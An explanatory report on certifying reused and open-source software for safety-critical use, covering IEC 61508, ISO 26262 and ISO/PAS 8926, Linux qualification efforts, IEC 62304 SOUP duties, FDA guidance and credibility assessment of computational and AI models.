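Other evidence is hard to create later. *Lessons learnt from IEC61508 software assessments* (Campbell, Phillips and Allsopp) describes audits of companies that supply naval equipment, and reports that compliance was very hard to demonstrate once detailed software design was under way or complete. One supplier had no records of its original designers' competence. Its protection functions had "always been used", but nobody knew how often they had needed to act. The auditors' confidence in the final software depended strongly on whether the supplier had written a software safety plan. This is one consultancy's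 experience, not a measured comparison, but it suggests that good tests cannot make up for every missing record.

### What Route 3S requires

Route 3S in IEC 61508 allows the use of software whose development did not comply with the standard, if an assessment shows that the software is fit for its new use. The CASS Association tells assessors to look for:

- requirements for the software in its new application, as precise as for any other software of the same systematic capability
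- evidence that the software has the safety properties it needs
- a design specification precise enough to show that the software meets those requirements
- a specification of how the software and hardware fit together
- systematic verification and validation, including tests and reviews of all parts of the code
- proof that functions the new system does not need cannot interfere with its safety
- a list of credible failure mechanisms, with measures against them
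- a plan for using the software that fixes its configuration, hardware and build tools, and justifies its use under the safety manual's assumptions.

Engineers can produce everything on this list without the original developers. For an operating system, though, reviewing all the code is a huge task, so a supplier has good reason to remove or disable whatever the new system does not need. Partitioning or extensive testing can address the functions that remain.

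A supplier can also combine routes. It might justify an old release from its service record, apply Route 3S to the changes made since, and develop all future changes in compliance with the standard. This could work well for a small product with complete records. For Linux, OSADL's objection to proven-in-use arguments would undermine the first step.

### Why clause 12 suits small components

ISO 26262 covers the qualification of existing software components in clause 12 of Part 8. The manufacturer specifies what the component must do, tests it against that specification, and shows that it suits the intended use. This works best when engineers can specify the component's behaviour completely. A cosine function, for example, has a mathematical definition, so a tester can recognise a wrong answer without knowing what the programmer intended.

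The Linux math library consists largely of functions that are easy to specify. In June 2024, the software company Red Hat announced that exida had certified the library to ASIL B (Red Hat, 2024). An operating system is much harder to specify because its behaviour depends on the order and timing of requests from many programs. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences, so they may miss a fault that appears only in the others.

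### How ISO/PAS 8926 classifies existing software

*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (ISO/PAS 8926, 2024) extends the rules to more complex software. The manufacturer grades the software on two kinds of uncertainty.

The first grade concerns provenance, or where the software came from. P1 means the developers followed a suitable standard, such as IEC 61508, DO-178C or a general software engineering standard. P2 means their process had gaps, but the resulting risk is low enough or manageable. P3 covers everything else.

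The second grade concerns complexity, which ISO defines as how difficult the software is to understand and verify. The manufacturer chooses the measures, such as the number of lines or of independent paths through the code, and explains why they are appropriate. The two grades together determine the class:

| Complexity | P1: suitable standard | P2: acceptable gaps | P3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
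| C1: no measure indicates high complexity | Class I | Class I | Class II |
| C2: high complexity, but acceptable | Class II | Class II | Class II |
| C3: all other cases | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

There are a few exceptions. Software graded P2 and C1 moves to Class II if gaps in its development require additional safety activities. Software graded P1 and C2 may move to Class I if evidence from its development suggests that its complexity adds little risk. Software that serves requirements with different ASILs cannot be in Class I unless the manufacturer treats all of it as having the highest of those ASILs.

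For every class of software, the manufacturer analyses the effect of putting this version and configuration into the new design. The analysis covers interfaces, timing, configuration data and unused functions, and whether the existing documents provide enough evidence. For Class I software, the manufacturer then follows clause 12. For Class II, it plans its own activities to evaluate whether the software is suitable and to verify its use. If the design documents are inadequate, engineers must work out the software's architecture and identify its parts from the software itself. They may then be able to divide a safety requirement among those parts.

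The manufacturer must also determine whether the software needs an external safety mechanism, which detects and controls the software's failures from outside. It needs one if a failure could violate a safety requirement and the software cannot reliably handle the failure itself. For example, if the kernel might run a braking task too late, a separate watchdog circuit could detect the missed deadline and switch the brakes to a backup.

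The classification depends heavily on what the manufacturer judges "acceptable" or "manageable". If the manufacturer grades a Linux kernel C3, the choice between P2 and P3 decides whether the kernel belongs in Class II or is not recommended. Two companies could classify the same code differently, but they must document their reasons, so a reviewer can at least challenge them.

ISO/PAS 8926 supplements and cross-references the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. The third edition is still in ballot, so manufacturers cannot assume that this classification will carry over unchanged.

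### Attempts to qualify Linux

OSADL launched SIL2LinuxMP in 2012 and planned to finish by mid-2014, with TÜV Rheinland assessing the result to SIL 2. The certificate was to cover the kernel, boot loader, root file system and C library bindings on an industrial computer board, but not the applications. The project would first collect arguments that Linux's development was equivalent to a compliant process, then apply them to specific hardware and software, adding tests where the arguments were insufficient. The project held workshops until 2018, but OSADL reports no certificate.

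ELISA, a Linux Foundation project, develops processes and tools that other organisations can use when seeking certification for their Linux-based systems. Its *Certifying Linux* (2024) reviews the lessons of SIL2LinuxMP and calls the use of Linux in safety-related systems "still a challenging activity". *Safety Linux vs Safe(ty) Linux* (Ahmann and Albertella, 2025), presented at an ELISA workshop, names Route 3S and clause 12 as the routes to certification.

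In May 2025, Red Hat announced that exida had certified its In-Vehicle Operating System to ASIL B under the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, as a safety element out of context. Car makers must satisfy the assumptions of use in Red Hat's safety guidance, and the certificate applies only to specific hardware, beginning with a Renesas chip. Red Hat also had to show that an entertainment or navigation program could not interfere with a safety function on the same computer.

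*A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel* (The Shape of Code, 2025), by the software researcher Derek Jones, describes how Red Hat replaced the missing specification. The company's engineers extracted requirements from the man pages, Linux's manual, and wrote tests for those requirements. Full traceability between requirements and tests still seemed to be on their to-do list.

Jones also roughly estimated that testing would require 24,000 test files, assuming 2,000 functions and 10,000 optional behaviours, each with one test of correct use and one of incorrect use. Testing combinations of options would multiply that number at least tenfold. A supplier could reduce the total considerably by leaving optional functions out of the kernel.

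Car makers may still prefer other systems for the most critical work. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (Simon, Hammi and colleagues, 2026) lists Red Hat's system in General Motors cars for infotainment and telematics, while QNX or VxWorks handles driver assistance and safety. The survey lists both QNX and VxWorks as ASIL D. It lists no formal certification for Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source software platform for cars.

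Like Red Hat, emlix reports success at this level. Its *Linux for Safety Applications* says that TÜV Nord assessed the company's approach positively in March 2024 for SIL 2 and ASIL B.

### Codethink and the Trustable Software Framework

Codethink, a British software company, is aiming for SIL 3 and ASIL D with CTRL OS, a Linux-based system. It uses the Trustable Software Framework, a method that links each expectation about the software to evidence and a confidence score.

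*Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment* (Moore, 2025) reports exida's first assessment of CTRL OS. The assessment covers four features: scheduling critical programs in real time, detecting when they exceed their time budgets, detecting when they miss deadlines, and terminating programs. A separate safety monitor and a watchdog guard the Linux scheduler, so the design does not rely on the scheduler alone. Integrators must satisfy the assumptions of use that apply to them.

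The assessors concluded that Codethink's processes met the relevant SIL 3 requirements. They reviewed its test plans but not the specific test results, and hardware was out of scope. Codethink (2025) announced in October that exida had also given the framework itself a positive assessment, again of the process. In March 2026, Codethink had not yet completed the full assessment of CTRL OS. So far, the SIL 3 finding applies to how the company develops the system, and exida has not confirmed that the finished system is ready for a SIL 3 function.

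A process assessment does have an advantage for software that changes as often as Linux. According to Moore, Codethink can modify CTRL OS without a new assessment if it follows the approved process, and exida will check its compliance in later audits. Security fixes can therefore reach users quickly. The FAA's acceptance of a reusable component, by contrast, does not cover any changed version.

Critics also questioned what the assessment claimed. In *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) argued that only a safety function in a particular system can have a SIL. CTRL OS was not attached to any reactor or vehicle, so he could not tell what exida had found it suitable for. He wrote that exida's reports on devices, by contrast, identify the safety requirements that a device can help to meet.

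Codethink's chairman, Paul Sherwood (2025), replied that, as he understood it, exida regarded CTRL OS as a safety mechanism with very high diagnostic coverage, meaning it detects nearly all the dangerous failures it is supposed to catch. That description fits the features that detect late or overrunning programs, but it is a much narrower claim than saying the whole operating system is suitable for SIL 3.

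In the same discussion, Martyn Thomas (2025) asked whether most of an assessment made for one safety function could be reused for another. IEC 61508's rules for compliant items suggest that it could, if the supplier specifies each function and its conditions of use. The four features of CTRL OS could provide such a specification, but each integrator would still have to show that these features meet the needs of its own safety function.

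### Whether the original intent was right

Evidence reconstructed after the fact may show only what the code does. The Shape of Code points out that source code cannot show what a program is supposed to do, although people often call an open-source program's code its specification. Requirements derived from the code can therefore preserve its mistakes, for example when a supplier upgrades a level C library.

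Route 3S partly answers this objection by requiring a specification for the new application. A car maker that needs a braking task to run every 10 milliseconds can specify this and test whether Linux does it, so the kernel developers' original intentions matter less.

This answer is weaker for an operating system certified out of context, because the supplier has no actual car to derive the requirements from. The man pages can reveal a fault where they differ from the code, but not where both contain the same mistake. A specification from another source is better. POSIX, a standard for operating system interfaces, defined 1,177 functions in its 2008 version, and Linux is highly compatible with it. But even full conformity to POSIX would not show that Linux responds safely when a brake controller fails.

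Unstated assumptions are the hardest to recover. If an engineer had rebuilt the specification of Ariane's inertial unit from its code, tests based on that specification would have counted the unit's shutdown as correct. The engineer would have found the danger only by asking how the unit could fail on Ariane 5's trajectory.

### Pre-trained models

The problem of intent is worse for a pre-trained model, a neural network that another organisation has already trained. Developers choose its data and training method, but nobody specifies what each of its parameters should do. IEC's 2025 draft of its new software requirements covers artificial intelligence only by referring to outside guidance. Sector bodies are writing separate rules, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and EASA's 2025 proposal on AI trustworthiness for aviation.

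The classification in ISO/PAS 8926 would fit such a model poorly. The program that runs a large network can be short with few branches, so measures based on code might suggest C1. But the network may have millions of parameters that nobody can interpret, which makes it very complex by ISO's definition. If the manufacturer also knew little about how the supplier had trained it, the model could end up as P3 and C3, the one combination that ISO does not recommend for safety-related use.

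## Limiting the harm from software of unknown provenance

Car makers add external safety mechanisms to some existing software, but medical device makers start by assuming that any software will fail. Their standard, IEC 62304, lets them use a component whose development nobody recorded, as long as they know what they need from it and control the harm it could do.

### The case for assuming failure

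Kaestner, a member of the working group that wrote IEC 62304, states in *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* that it is nearly impossible to estimate how likely software is to fail. A manufacturer that assumes the software will fail does not need that estimate. Nor does it need the supplier's records, which may not exist, or years of service history for the same version.

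The manufacturer usually knows its own device much better than it knows someone else's code. One well-placed safeguard in the device can stop many software faults, including faults that nobody has found. The Therac-20's independent circuits did this, but the Therac-25 was built without them. Such a safeguard can also keep working when the supplier releases a new version of the software.

New versions are a serious problem for anyone who relies on experience instead. Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, in *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, give a worst-case bound on the mean time to failure:

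MTTF ≥ e × t / (N × d)

Here t is the total time in use, N is the number of faults at first release, d is the number of times a fault causes a failure before the developers fix it, and e is about 2.718. Suppose a library started with 10 faults, its developers fix each one after its first failure, and users have run it for 1,000 years in total. The bound is about 272 years. A new version adds functions with five new faults. After a year of use, those faults alone reduce the bound to about half a year. Releases that only fix bugs improve reliability, but a product that keeps gaining functions may never become more reliable.

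### From "uncertain pedigree" to "unknown provenance"

Bishop and his colleagues worked for Adelard, a British consultancy. According to Adelard, Britain's Health and Safety Executive commissioned the firm to study how engineers could use existing software in safety systems and still comply with IEC 61508. The two resulting reports, published in 2001, used SOUP to mean "software of uncertain pedigree".

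The researchers advised engineers to list the dangerous failures of each component while choosing the system's design. The engineers could then isolate the component, run a different product alongside it, or add an external interlock. They could also put the component in a "wrapper", a layer of code that restricts which functions the system can use and checks the results. If they could show that a failure was unlikely enough, they did not need a defence against it.

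In IEC 62304, published in 2006, SOUP stands for "software of unknown provenance". The definition, as quoted by the Johner Institute, covers generally available software that was not developed for the medical device, and older software without adequate development records. A company's own code can therefore be SOUP. A note added in 2015 prevents manufacturers from claiming that a device's entire software system is SOUP.

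The institute is sceptical of suppliers who advertise SOUP as certified to IEC 62304. The standard governs the development process, so the certificate is poor evidence of the product's quality.

### How software gets its class

The amount of work depends on the software's safety class. Class A software cannot cause injury, or leaves only an acceptable risk of it. Class B software could cause a non-serious injury. Class C software could cause death or serious injury, which includes permanent damage and any injury that needs treatment to prevent such damage.

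Kaestner describes three steps for assigning the class. The manufacturer first identifies the hazardous situations that a software failure could lead to. It then considers how well controls outside the software would deal with each one. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the software is class A. If not, the severity of the possible injury determines whether it is class B or class C.

The manufacturer assumes a 100 per cent probability of software failure, but the risk may still be low because a failure does not always lead to harm. According to the Johner Institute, manufacturers tend to overlook that the 100 per cent assumption applies only to choosing the software's safety class.

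According to IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the 2015 amendment added this risk-based approach. A good control outside the software can now lower even potentially lethal software to class A, the lowest class. Checks inside the software cannot lower its class, because software can always fail. The device's medical benefits cannot lower it either.

### What the manufacturer must do

Software of unknown provenance (SOUP) takes the safety class of the software around it, and the manufacturer then has seven duties. A Siemens record template is the source for which classes the second and third duties apply to, and Kaestner is the source for which classes require segregation.

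1. Identify the item by name, manufacturer and exact version.
2. State the functions and performance the device needs from it (classes B and C). For an operating system, these might include disk access and running several tasks at once, but not every feature it offers.
3. State the hardware and software it needs in order to work, such as memory, a processor type or another library (classes B and C).
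4. Review the supplier's published list of anomalies, or known problems, for any that could create a hazard in this device. This matters most in classes B and C, because a failure of class A software does not create an unacceptable risk.
5. Segregate it from other software where risk control depends on keeping them apart (class C only).
6. Test it in the device against the stated requirements.
7. Assess every update, and plan for the day the supplier stops supporting it.

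None of these duties requires the manufacturer to audit the supplier, but they continue after the device goes on sale. The Johner Institute lists complaints, release notes, regulators' incident databases and security databases as sources of new information about SOUP. If a problem turns up, the manufacturer may have to replace the component, disable a function or tell customers to stop using the device. The IEC considers maintenance as important as development because many incidents relate to servicing, including unsuitable software updates.

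### Legacy software

Legacy software is a complete medical software system that is lawfully on sale but whose manufacturer cannot show that it followed the current edition of the standard. This may be because the software is older than that edition, a new feature turned an ordinary program into a medical device, or a change in the law brought the program under medical regulation.

The IEC added a separate path for these products in 2015 to help manufacturers comply with European directives. The manufacturer reviews incidents from the field and compares its records with those the standard requires, instead of repeating the whole development process. It then produces the missing evidence that matters for safety and explains in writing why the software can stay in use.

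### A numerical library in an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. Suppose a sedative pump sets its flow rate by solving a small set of equations with an open-source numerical library. The rate should never exceed 20 millilitres an hour. An overdose could stop the patient's breathing, so without controls outside the software, the software is class C.

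The manufacturer records that it uses version 3.2 of the library, which processor and compiler the library needs, and that the answer must be accurate to 0.1 per cent and arrive within 50 milliseconds. The one relevant anomaly on the library's bug list is that the solver can stop early when two equations are nearly identical and return an unfinished answer without reporting an error. In this pump, this fault could change a rate of 10 millilitres an hour to 900.

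The manufacturer therefore adds a dose limiter with its own processor and flow sensor. If the flow exceeds 25 millilitres an hour, the limiter stops the pump within 10 seconds. At 900 millilitres an hour, the patient receives 2.5 millilitres in that time, so the limiter contains the anomaly if doctors have established that 4 millilitres at once is safe. With a 30-second cut-off, the patient would receive 7.5 millilitres, which is too much. Testers give the solver nearly identical equations. In a separate test, they force the flow to 900 millilitres an hour and time the cut-off.

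The limiter cannot catch every error. If the correct rate is 5 millilitres an hour and the solver returns 20, the flow stays below the limit but the patient receives four times the intended dose. A wrapper could catch this error by substituting the answer into the equations and rejecting it if they do not balance. This makes the pump safer but does not lower the software's class, because the wrapper is part of the same software. If the risk remaining with the limiter in place is unacceptable but could involve only non-serious injuries, the limiter lowers the software to class B.

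Version 3.3 of the library later fixes the solver. The manufacturer can leave the limiter unchanged, but still has to check whether the new version is accurate and fast enough and whether its hardware or software requirements have changed, and then repeat the tests.

### The FDA's approach to off-the-shelf software

The FDA uses the term "off-the-shelf software" for a generally available component whose life cycle the device manufacturer does not fully control. The FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), which is not legally binding, leaves the manufacturer responsible for the device's safety. It lists six questions: what the software is, what computer system it needs, how the manufacturer will ensure users take the right actions, what the software does, how the manufacturer knows it works, and how the manufacturer will keep track of it.

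The answers largely overlap with the duties in IEC 62304, but some details are stricter. The manufacturer should test the device with the exact version of the component it will use, and validate the device separately with every other version allowed. After adding or changing a component, the manufacturer should retest the whole system, since the component may contain unknown code paths. Ideally, the device also checks its software versions at start-up, and warns the operator and shuts down safely if they are wrong.

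The FDA gives less credit for outside controls than IEC 62304 does. It bases the amount of documentation it expects on the risks of the whole device before any controls, so the infusion pump would need the fuller "enhanced" documentation even with its limiter. The manufacturer would then have to assure the FDA that the library's developers used suitable methods. A commercial supplier can send confidential records straight to the agency, but a group of volunteers may have no such records. Without this assurance, the library may be unsuitable for the pump unless the limiter and any other controls make the remaining risk acceptable.

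### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a device, including those that other components depend on. US law requires one for "cyber devices", which are broadly devices with software that can connect to the internet. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends a machine-readable list, along with each component's level of support, the date its support ends and all its known vulnerabilities.

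The list helps because a manufacturer may not know everything it has reused. The pump's numerical library might include a smaller library that the manufacturer never chose. If someone reports a flaw in the smaller library, the manufacturer can search its lists to find every affected device. The FDA cites two sets of vulnerabilities, URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, that occurred in widely used components and so raised safety concerns about a broad range of devices.

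The possibility of attack is another reason to assume that the software will fail, because an attacker may be able to deliberately trigger a fault that ordinary use would almost never trigger. The FDA holds that nobody can calculate the likelihood of an attack from past data, and that manufacturers should therefore assess how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness.

### What the second edition would change

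The draft second edition of IEC 62304 keeps the requirements for software of unknown provenance (SOUP). *Medical device software*, a page from Britain's national standards body, BSI, gives the draft's scope, which extends the standard from medical device software to health software in general. Makers of products such as hospital information systems would have the same duties as medical device makers for the components they reuse.

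The segregation duty currently applies only to class C, so the proposed merger of classes B and C makes it less certain. The Johner Institute reports that manufacturers might be able to keep a similar distinction within the new upper level by describing it in their development plans. The provisions on legacy software would move to an annex.

The draft also covers health software that uses artificial intelligence, but it does not cover the quality of the software's data or how to validate behaviour learned in training. A manufacturer could document another company's pre-trained model as SOUP, but would need other guidance to test what the model had learned.

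### Where containment fails

The limiter works because it can detect a dangerous flow rate without solving the equations. Often no such independent check exists. For example, Bishop and colleagues describe DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises companies on protecting against dust explosions. Its users would notice if Windows crashed, but they might not recognise bad advice.

The developers therefore needed evidence about the program itself. They aimed to show that it would give a dangerous answer in fewer than one in 1,000 consultations. They used statistical tests, analysis of the code and a method of calculation that reveals numerical instability.

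Containment also requires a safe way to respond to a failure. Stopping the pump protects a sedated patient, but it could kill a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug. That patient would need a backup pump or a nurse who could respond to an alarm in time.

The control must also be independent of the main software. If the limiter took its flow readings from the main software, or used the same numerical library, one fault could make both fail. Overestimating a control's effectiveness is especially dangerous under IEC 62304, because it can lower the software's safety class and so reduce the work that might have found the fault.

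An anomaly list includes only what someone has noticed and reported, and users are more likely to report a crash than a slightly wrong number. A list may be empty because few people use the library, or long because the library is popular and its maintainers record bugs carefully. If nobody had reported the solver fault, the limiter would still have stopped a flow of 900 millilitres an hour, but the manufacturer might never have written the wrapper, the only defence against smaller errors.

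Bills of materials have a similar weakness, since they help manufacturers trace known flaws but not find unknown ones. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they discovered each known vulnerability, which helps reviewers judge how thorough the search was. Bishop and colleagues recommend using new SOUP in less critical systems first, where undiscovered faults are likely to do less harm.

An interlock cannot protect against a wrong answer that people have already used to design or approve a device. If a simulation overestimates an implant's strength, the weak implant may reach patients even though no software in the device has failed. The FDA has separate rules for judging such simulations.

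## Judging a computational model for one stated use

A manufacturer needs good reason to trust a simulation's prediction before using it to decide whether an implant is strong enough. Regulators assess this trust, or credibility, for one question at a time. Some programmes also accept a model for repeated use, but only within stated limits.

### Why no model is credible in general

Every model leaves something out, so its accuracy can be judged only for a particular prediction under particular conditions. For example, engineers might simulate a stent, a metal mesh tube that holds an artery open, and treat the artery as a smooth cylinder. The model may accurately predict how far the stent will expand, but not the extra stress where a hard deposit in the artery bends part of the mesh.

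The accuracy a model needs also depends on the decision it is used for. Engineers calculate a safety factor by dividing the stress that a metal can withstand repeatedly by the stress they expect. If a model understates the stress by 12 per cent, a predicted safety factor of 1.5 is really 1.32, which is still safe, but a predicted factor of 1.1 is really 0.97, so the stent would eventually break.

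The harm an error could do also varies. A company can use a rough model to choose between two prototypes if it will test the chosen one anyway. If nobody will test it, patients bear the risk of an error. A single standard of evidence would be too strict for the first use or too lenient for the second.

According to the abstract of the FDA's guidance on simulations, the agency often receives submissions from manufacturers that don't clearly explain why a model is credible for its context of use. The context of use is the model's role and scope in answering a particular question.

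### The framework for medical devices

V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' 2018 standard, implicitly assumes that manufacturers will check a model against well-controlled laboratory tests. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) extends the approach to other evidence, such as data from animals and patients. This nonbinding guidance covers models built on scientific principles, such as the laws of physics, but not purely statistical or machine-learning models.

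Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist who presented the guidance in a webinar, divides the process into nine steps:

1. State the question of interest.
2. State the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Identify the evidence to collect.
5. Choose the factors on which to grade that evidence, and a target for each.
6. Explain why the planned evidence would be adequate.
7. Carry out the plan.
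8. Judge whether the results are adequate.
9. Report on the model's credibility.

The question of interest must concern the real world, not the model, and must be narrower than "Is the device safe?" The context of use describes what the manufacturer will model, the main inputs and outputs, and any other evidence that will help answer the question.

Model risk is the possibility that the simulation will contribute to a wrong decision that harms someone. It does not measure how likely the model is to be wrong. It combines two ratings:

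- Model influence is the weight of the simulation compared with other evidence. It is high when the simulation is the only evidence.
- Decision consequence is the harm that could follow from a wrong answer to the question. It takes account of both the severity and the probability of the harm, but not of how the manufacturer uses the model.

The same reasoning applies to a simulation inside a device's software. In the FDA's 2024 webinar, Pathmanathan explained that the simulation's influence may be fairly low if a doctor also considers other information, but is high if the program's output alone determines the treatment.

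### Four ways a prediction can fail

Code verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly. For example, engineers can run the program on a simple beam whose exact stress they know from a formula.

Calculation verification estimates the numerical error in a particular simulation. A computer cannot calculate the stress at every point of a stent, so engineers divide the stent into small elements. Suppose the highest predicted stress is 184 megapascals with elements of 0.2 millimetres, 196 with elements half that size, and 199 when they halve the size again. The increase falls from 12 to 3, a factor of four. If each further halving also adds a quarter of the previous increase, the remaining increases add up to 3/4 + 3/16 + …, or 1 megapascal. The predicted stress would therefore approach 200 megapascals, so the finest simulation is about 0.5 per cent too low.

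Validation compares the model with reality. Engineers might squeeze real stents in a laboratory and check whether they deform as the model predicted. A program can pass both kinds of verification and still fail validation if it accurately solves the wrong equations.

Applicability is how far this evidence bears on the intended use. A model can be valid for every condition that engineers tested and still be unsuitable for the next project. If the laboratory squeezed the stents by 5 per cent of their diameter but the heaviest load in a patient squeezes them by 10 per cent, the tests support the model much less at the load that matters most. Deformation tests also give only indirect evidence about fracture.

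### Eight categories of evidence

The FDA guidance sorts evidence into eight categories, which it does not rank. Pathmanathan lists them:

| Category | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Code verification results | Tests for errors in the program |
| Model calibration evidence | How well the model fits data after engineers adjust its parameters to those data |
| Bench test validation | Comparison with independent laboratory tests |
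| In vivo validation | Comparison with independent data from animals or patients |
| Population-based validation | Comparison of a group of simulated patients with data on a real population |
| Emergent model behaviour | Known real-world behaviour that the model reproduces although nobody built it in |
| Model plausibility | Reasons to accept the equations, assumptions and inputs |
| Calculation verification and uncertainty analysis for the context of use | Estimates of error in the simulations that will answer the question |

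Calibration is weaker evidence than validation because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit the data used to build it and still predict new data badly. In population-based validation, simulated patients can match the real average even if the model is wrong about most individuals, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Manufacturers do not need all eight categories. The FDA recommends that they provide code verification, calculation verification, and some evidence that the model can reproduce real-world behaviour. Validation is the obvious choice for the last of these, but calibration, emergent behaviour or plausibility may also contribute.

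### Setting targets and judging the result

A credibility factor is an aspect of the evidence that a manufacturer can grade. For laboratory tests, one factor is the number of samples. Pathmanathan gives three grades: a single sample, several samples but too few to be statistically relevant, and a statistically relevant number. A medium model risk could justify the middle grade. If the risk falls between two grades, the FDA's default is the higher one, but the manufacturer can argue for another. Some factors may be graded above the level the risk suggests and others below it.

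Before gathering the evidence, the manufacturer explains why it would be sufficient if the results came out as expected. The FDA recommends submitting this plan for comment. After getting the results, the manufacturer judges whether they are sufficient, considering whether it tested every relevant feature of the model and how close the predictions came to any safety limit.

A model can miss an accuracy target and still be adequate. Suppose the plan allowed an error of 10 per cent and the tests found 12 per cent. A predicted safety factor of 1.5 is high enough to tolerate this error, but a factor of 1.1 is not. Accepting a missed target can therefore be sensible, but it also lets a manufacturer look for excuses after seeing the results. A plan written in advance helps by letting a reviewer see which target the manufacturer missed.

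### One implant, assessed twice

The FDA's worked example concerns a metal implant that might break after repeated loading. The question of interest is whether the implant resists this fatigue under the worst radial loads the manufacturer expects. In the stated context of use, the manufacturer estimates safety factors by combining simulations with fatigue tests on real implants.

Suppose the simulation predicts a stress of 200 megapascals and the metal can withstand 300, which gives a safety factor of 1.5. The manufacturer also tests implants over millions of load cycles. If these tests cover the worst size and loads, a badly wrong prediction would probably show up as broken implants, so the manufacturer could rate the model's influence as low. A fracture in a patient could cause serious injury or death, so the decision consequence is high. Together these ratings might give a medium model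 risk.

Now suppose the manufacturer drops the fatigue tests and relies on the simulation alone. The FDA does not work through this case, but its rule for influence settles the main point:

| | Simulation with fatigue tests | Simulation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prediction | Safety factor of 1.5 | Safety factor of 1.5 |
| Model influence | Low | High |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
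| Model risk | Medium | High |
| Samples for validation | Several | A statistically relevant number |
| Validation loads | Some distance from the worst case may be acceptable | Up to the worst case |
| Evidence about fracture | The fatigue tests supply it directly | The manufacturer must show that the model predicts fracture |

The last three rows describe a reasonable plan, not fixed requirements. The program, its equations and its numerical error are the same in both columns, and the manufacturer can use the same code verification results. But the simulation now has to support a conclusion that the fatigue tests used to support.

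The manufacturer may still have to break some real implants to show that the model predicts fracture, so dropping the fatigue tests may save less than it seems to. The saving is larger if the tests used to check the model can also support predictions for many sizes or later designs.

A participant in the webinar asked whether a company could seek approval for a device in the highest risk class based only on simulations. Finn Donaldson, who leads an FDA review team, thought this was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel", because influence and consequence would both be at or near their maximum. He expected that combining simulated and real clinical data would be easier.

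### ICH M15: the same approach for drugs

Drug companies use models to predict, for example, how a dose will affect patients they have not studied. ICH's *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), known as M15, sets out how to assess these predictions. ICH, an international body of drug regulators and industry associations, adopted it on 29 January. The FDA (2026) issued the text as non-binding guidance in June, and the European Medicines Agency's version (EMA, 2026) took effect on 23 July. Unlike the FDA's guidance for devices, M15 covers machine-learning models as well as those based on scientific principles.

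M15 adapts V&V 40's concepts. The company rates influence and the "consequence of wrong decision" as low, medium or high, and combines them into a model risk. Two low ratings give a low risk, and two high ratings give a high one. If the ratings differ, the more important of the two may determine the result. The company has to justify every rating, and a higher risk requires a more demanding evaluation of the model.

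M15 also introduces a rating for model impact, which is how far the proposed use of modelling departs from what regulators normally expect. Suppose a company wants to use a model instead of a trial to choose a dose for adolescents. The impact is low if regulators already accept such predictions for similar drugs, and high if they would normally require a trial. Impact does not measure danger, so the harm from a wrong dose could be the same in both cases. A high rating gives the company a good reason to approach the regulator early.

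The company first verifies that the model's code is free of errors, its equations correctly express its assumptions, and its calculations are accurate. It then assesses validation and applicability together, comparing the model with data and existing knowledge (validation) and considering whether the data and model are adequate for each intended use (applicability). It also tests how much the predictions depend on particular data and assumptions. ICH encourages comparison with independent data, and some uses may require it.

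Companies should complete a separate assessment table for each question. If a new question arises after a report on a model is finished, the company can refer to that report and document only the additional evaluation elsewhere, but it must assess influence, consequence and applicability again.

### The FDA's draft on AI models for drugs

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies these ideas to AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its process has seven steps: define the question, define the context of use, assess the model risk, plan how to establish credibility, carry out the plan, document the results and any deviations from the plan, and decide whether the model is adequate.

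The FDA gives two examples of how to rate model risk. In one, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. In a new trial, the company wants to use an AI model to decide which participants can safely go home. The model is the only basis for this decision, so its influence is high. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because a participant could be left without treatment during a dangerous reaction. The model risk is therefore high.

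Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system uses images to check how full each vial is. The FDA rates the consequence of an error as high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the FDA rates the influence as low and the overall risk as medium. The low rating is debatable, because the AI system may be the only check on a single underfilled vial. The sample is a good check on the filling line as a whole, but if the manufacturer measures 50 vials from a batch of 10,000, it has only a 0.5 per cent chance of measuring any particular underfilled one.

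The plan for establishing credibility is the part that differs most from the process for a physics-based model. An AI model may have no equations that an expert can compare with known science, so the company describes how it collected the data, trained the model and kept the test data separate. If the company started from a pre-trained model, it states how it obtained that model and what data the original developers used. If people will make decisions with the model's help, the tests should measure how well the people and the model perform together.

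If the evidence is insufficient, the company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test the model more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use. Adding other evidence, introducing controls and revising the context of use leave the model unchanged and affect only how the company relies on it.

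A model may also become less credible after approval. Its inputs may drift from the training data, for example when a factory changes its equipment. Manufacturers should therefore monitor the model's performance and repeat parts of the assessment when a change affects that performance.

The document is apparently still a draft, because the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* web page still listed the January 2025 version in June 2026. In January 2026, the FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles on AI in drug development, but these do not finalise the draft. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reported in July that the departures of the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. The acting commissioner said AI remained a priority.

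### Virtual tests of automated vehicles

Car makers cannot stage every dangerous traffic situation on a test track. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows them to submit virtual tests if they show that their simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce measured data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what skills their users need, and whether they suit the driving system and its operating conditions. It also distinguishes between code verification, calculation verification and validation.

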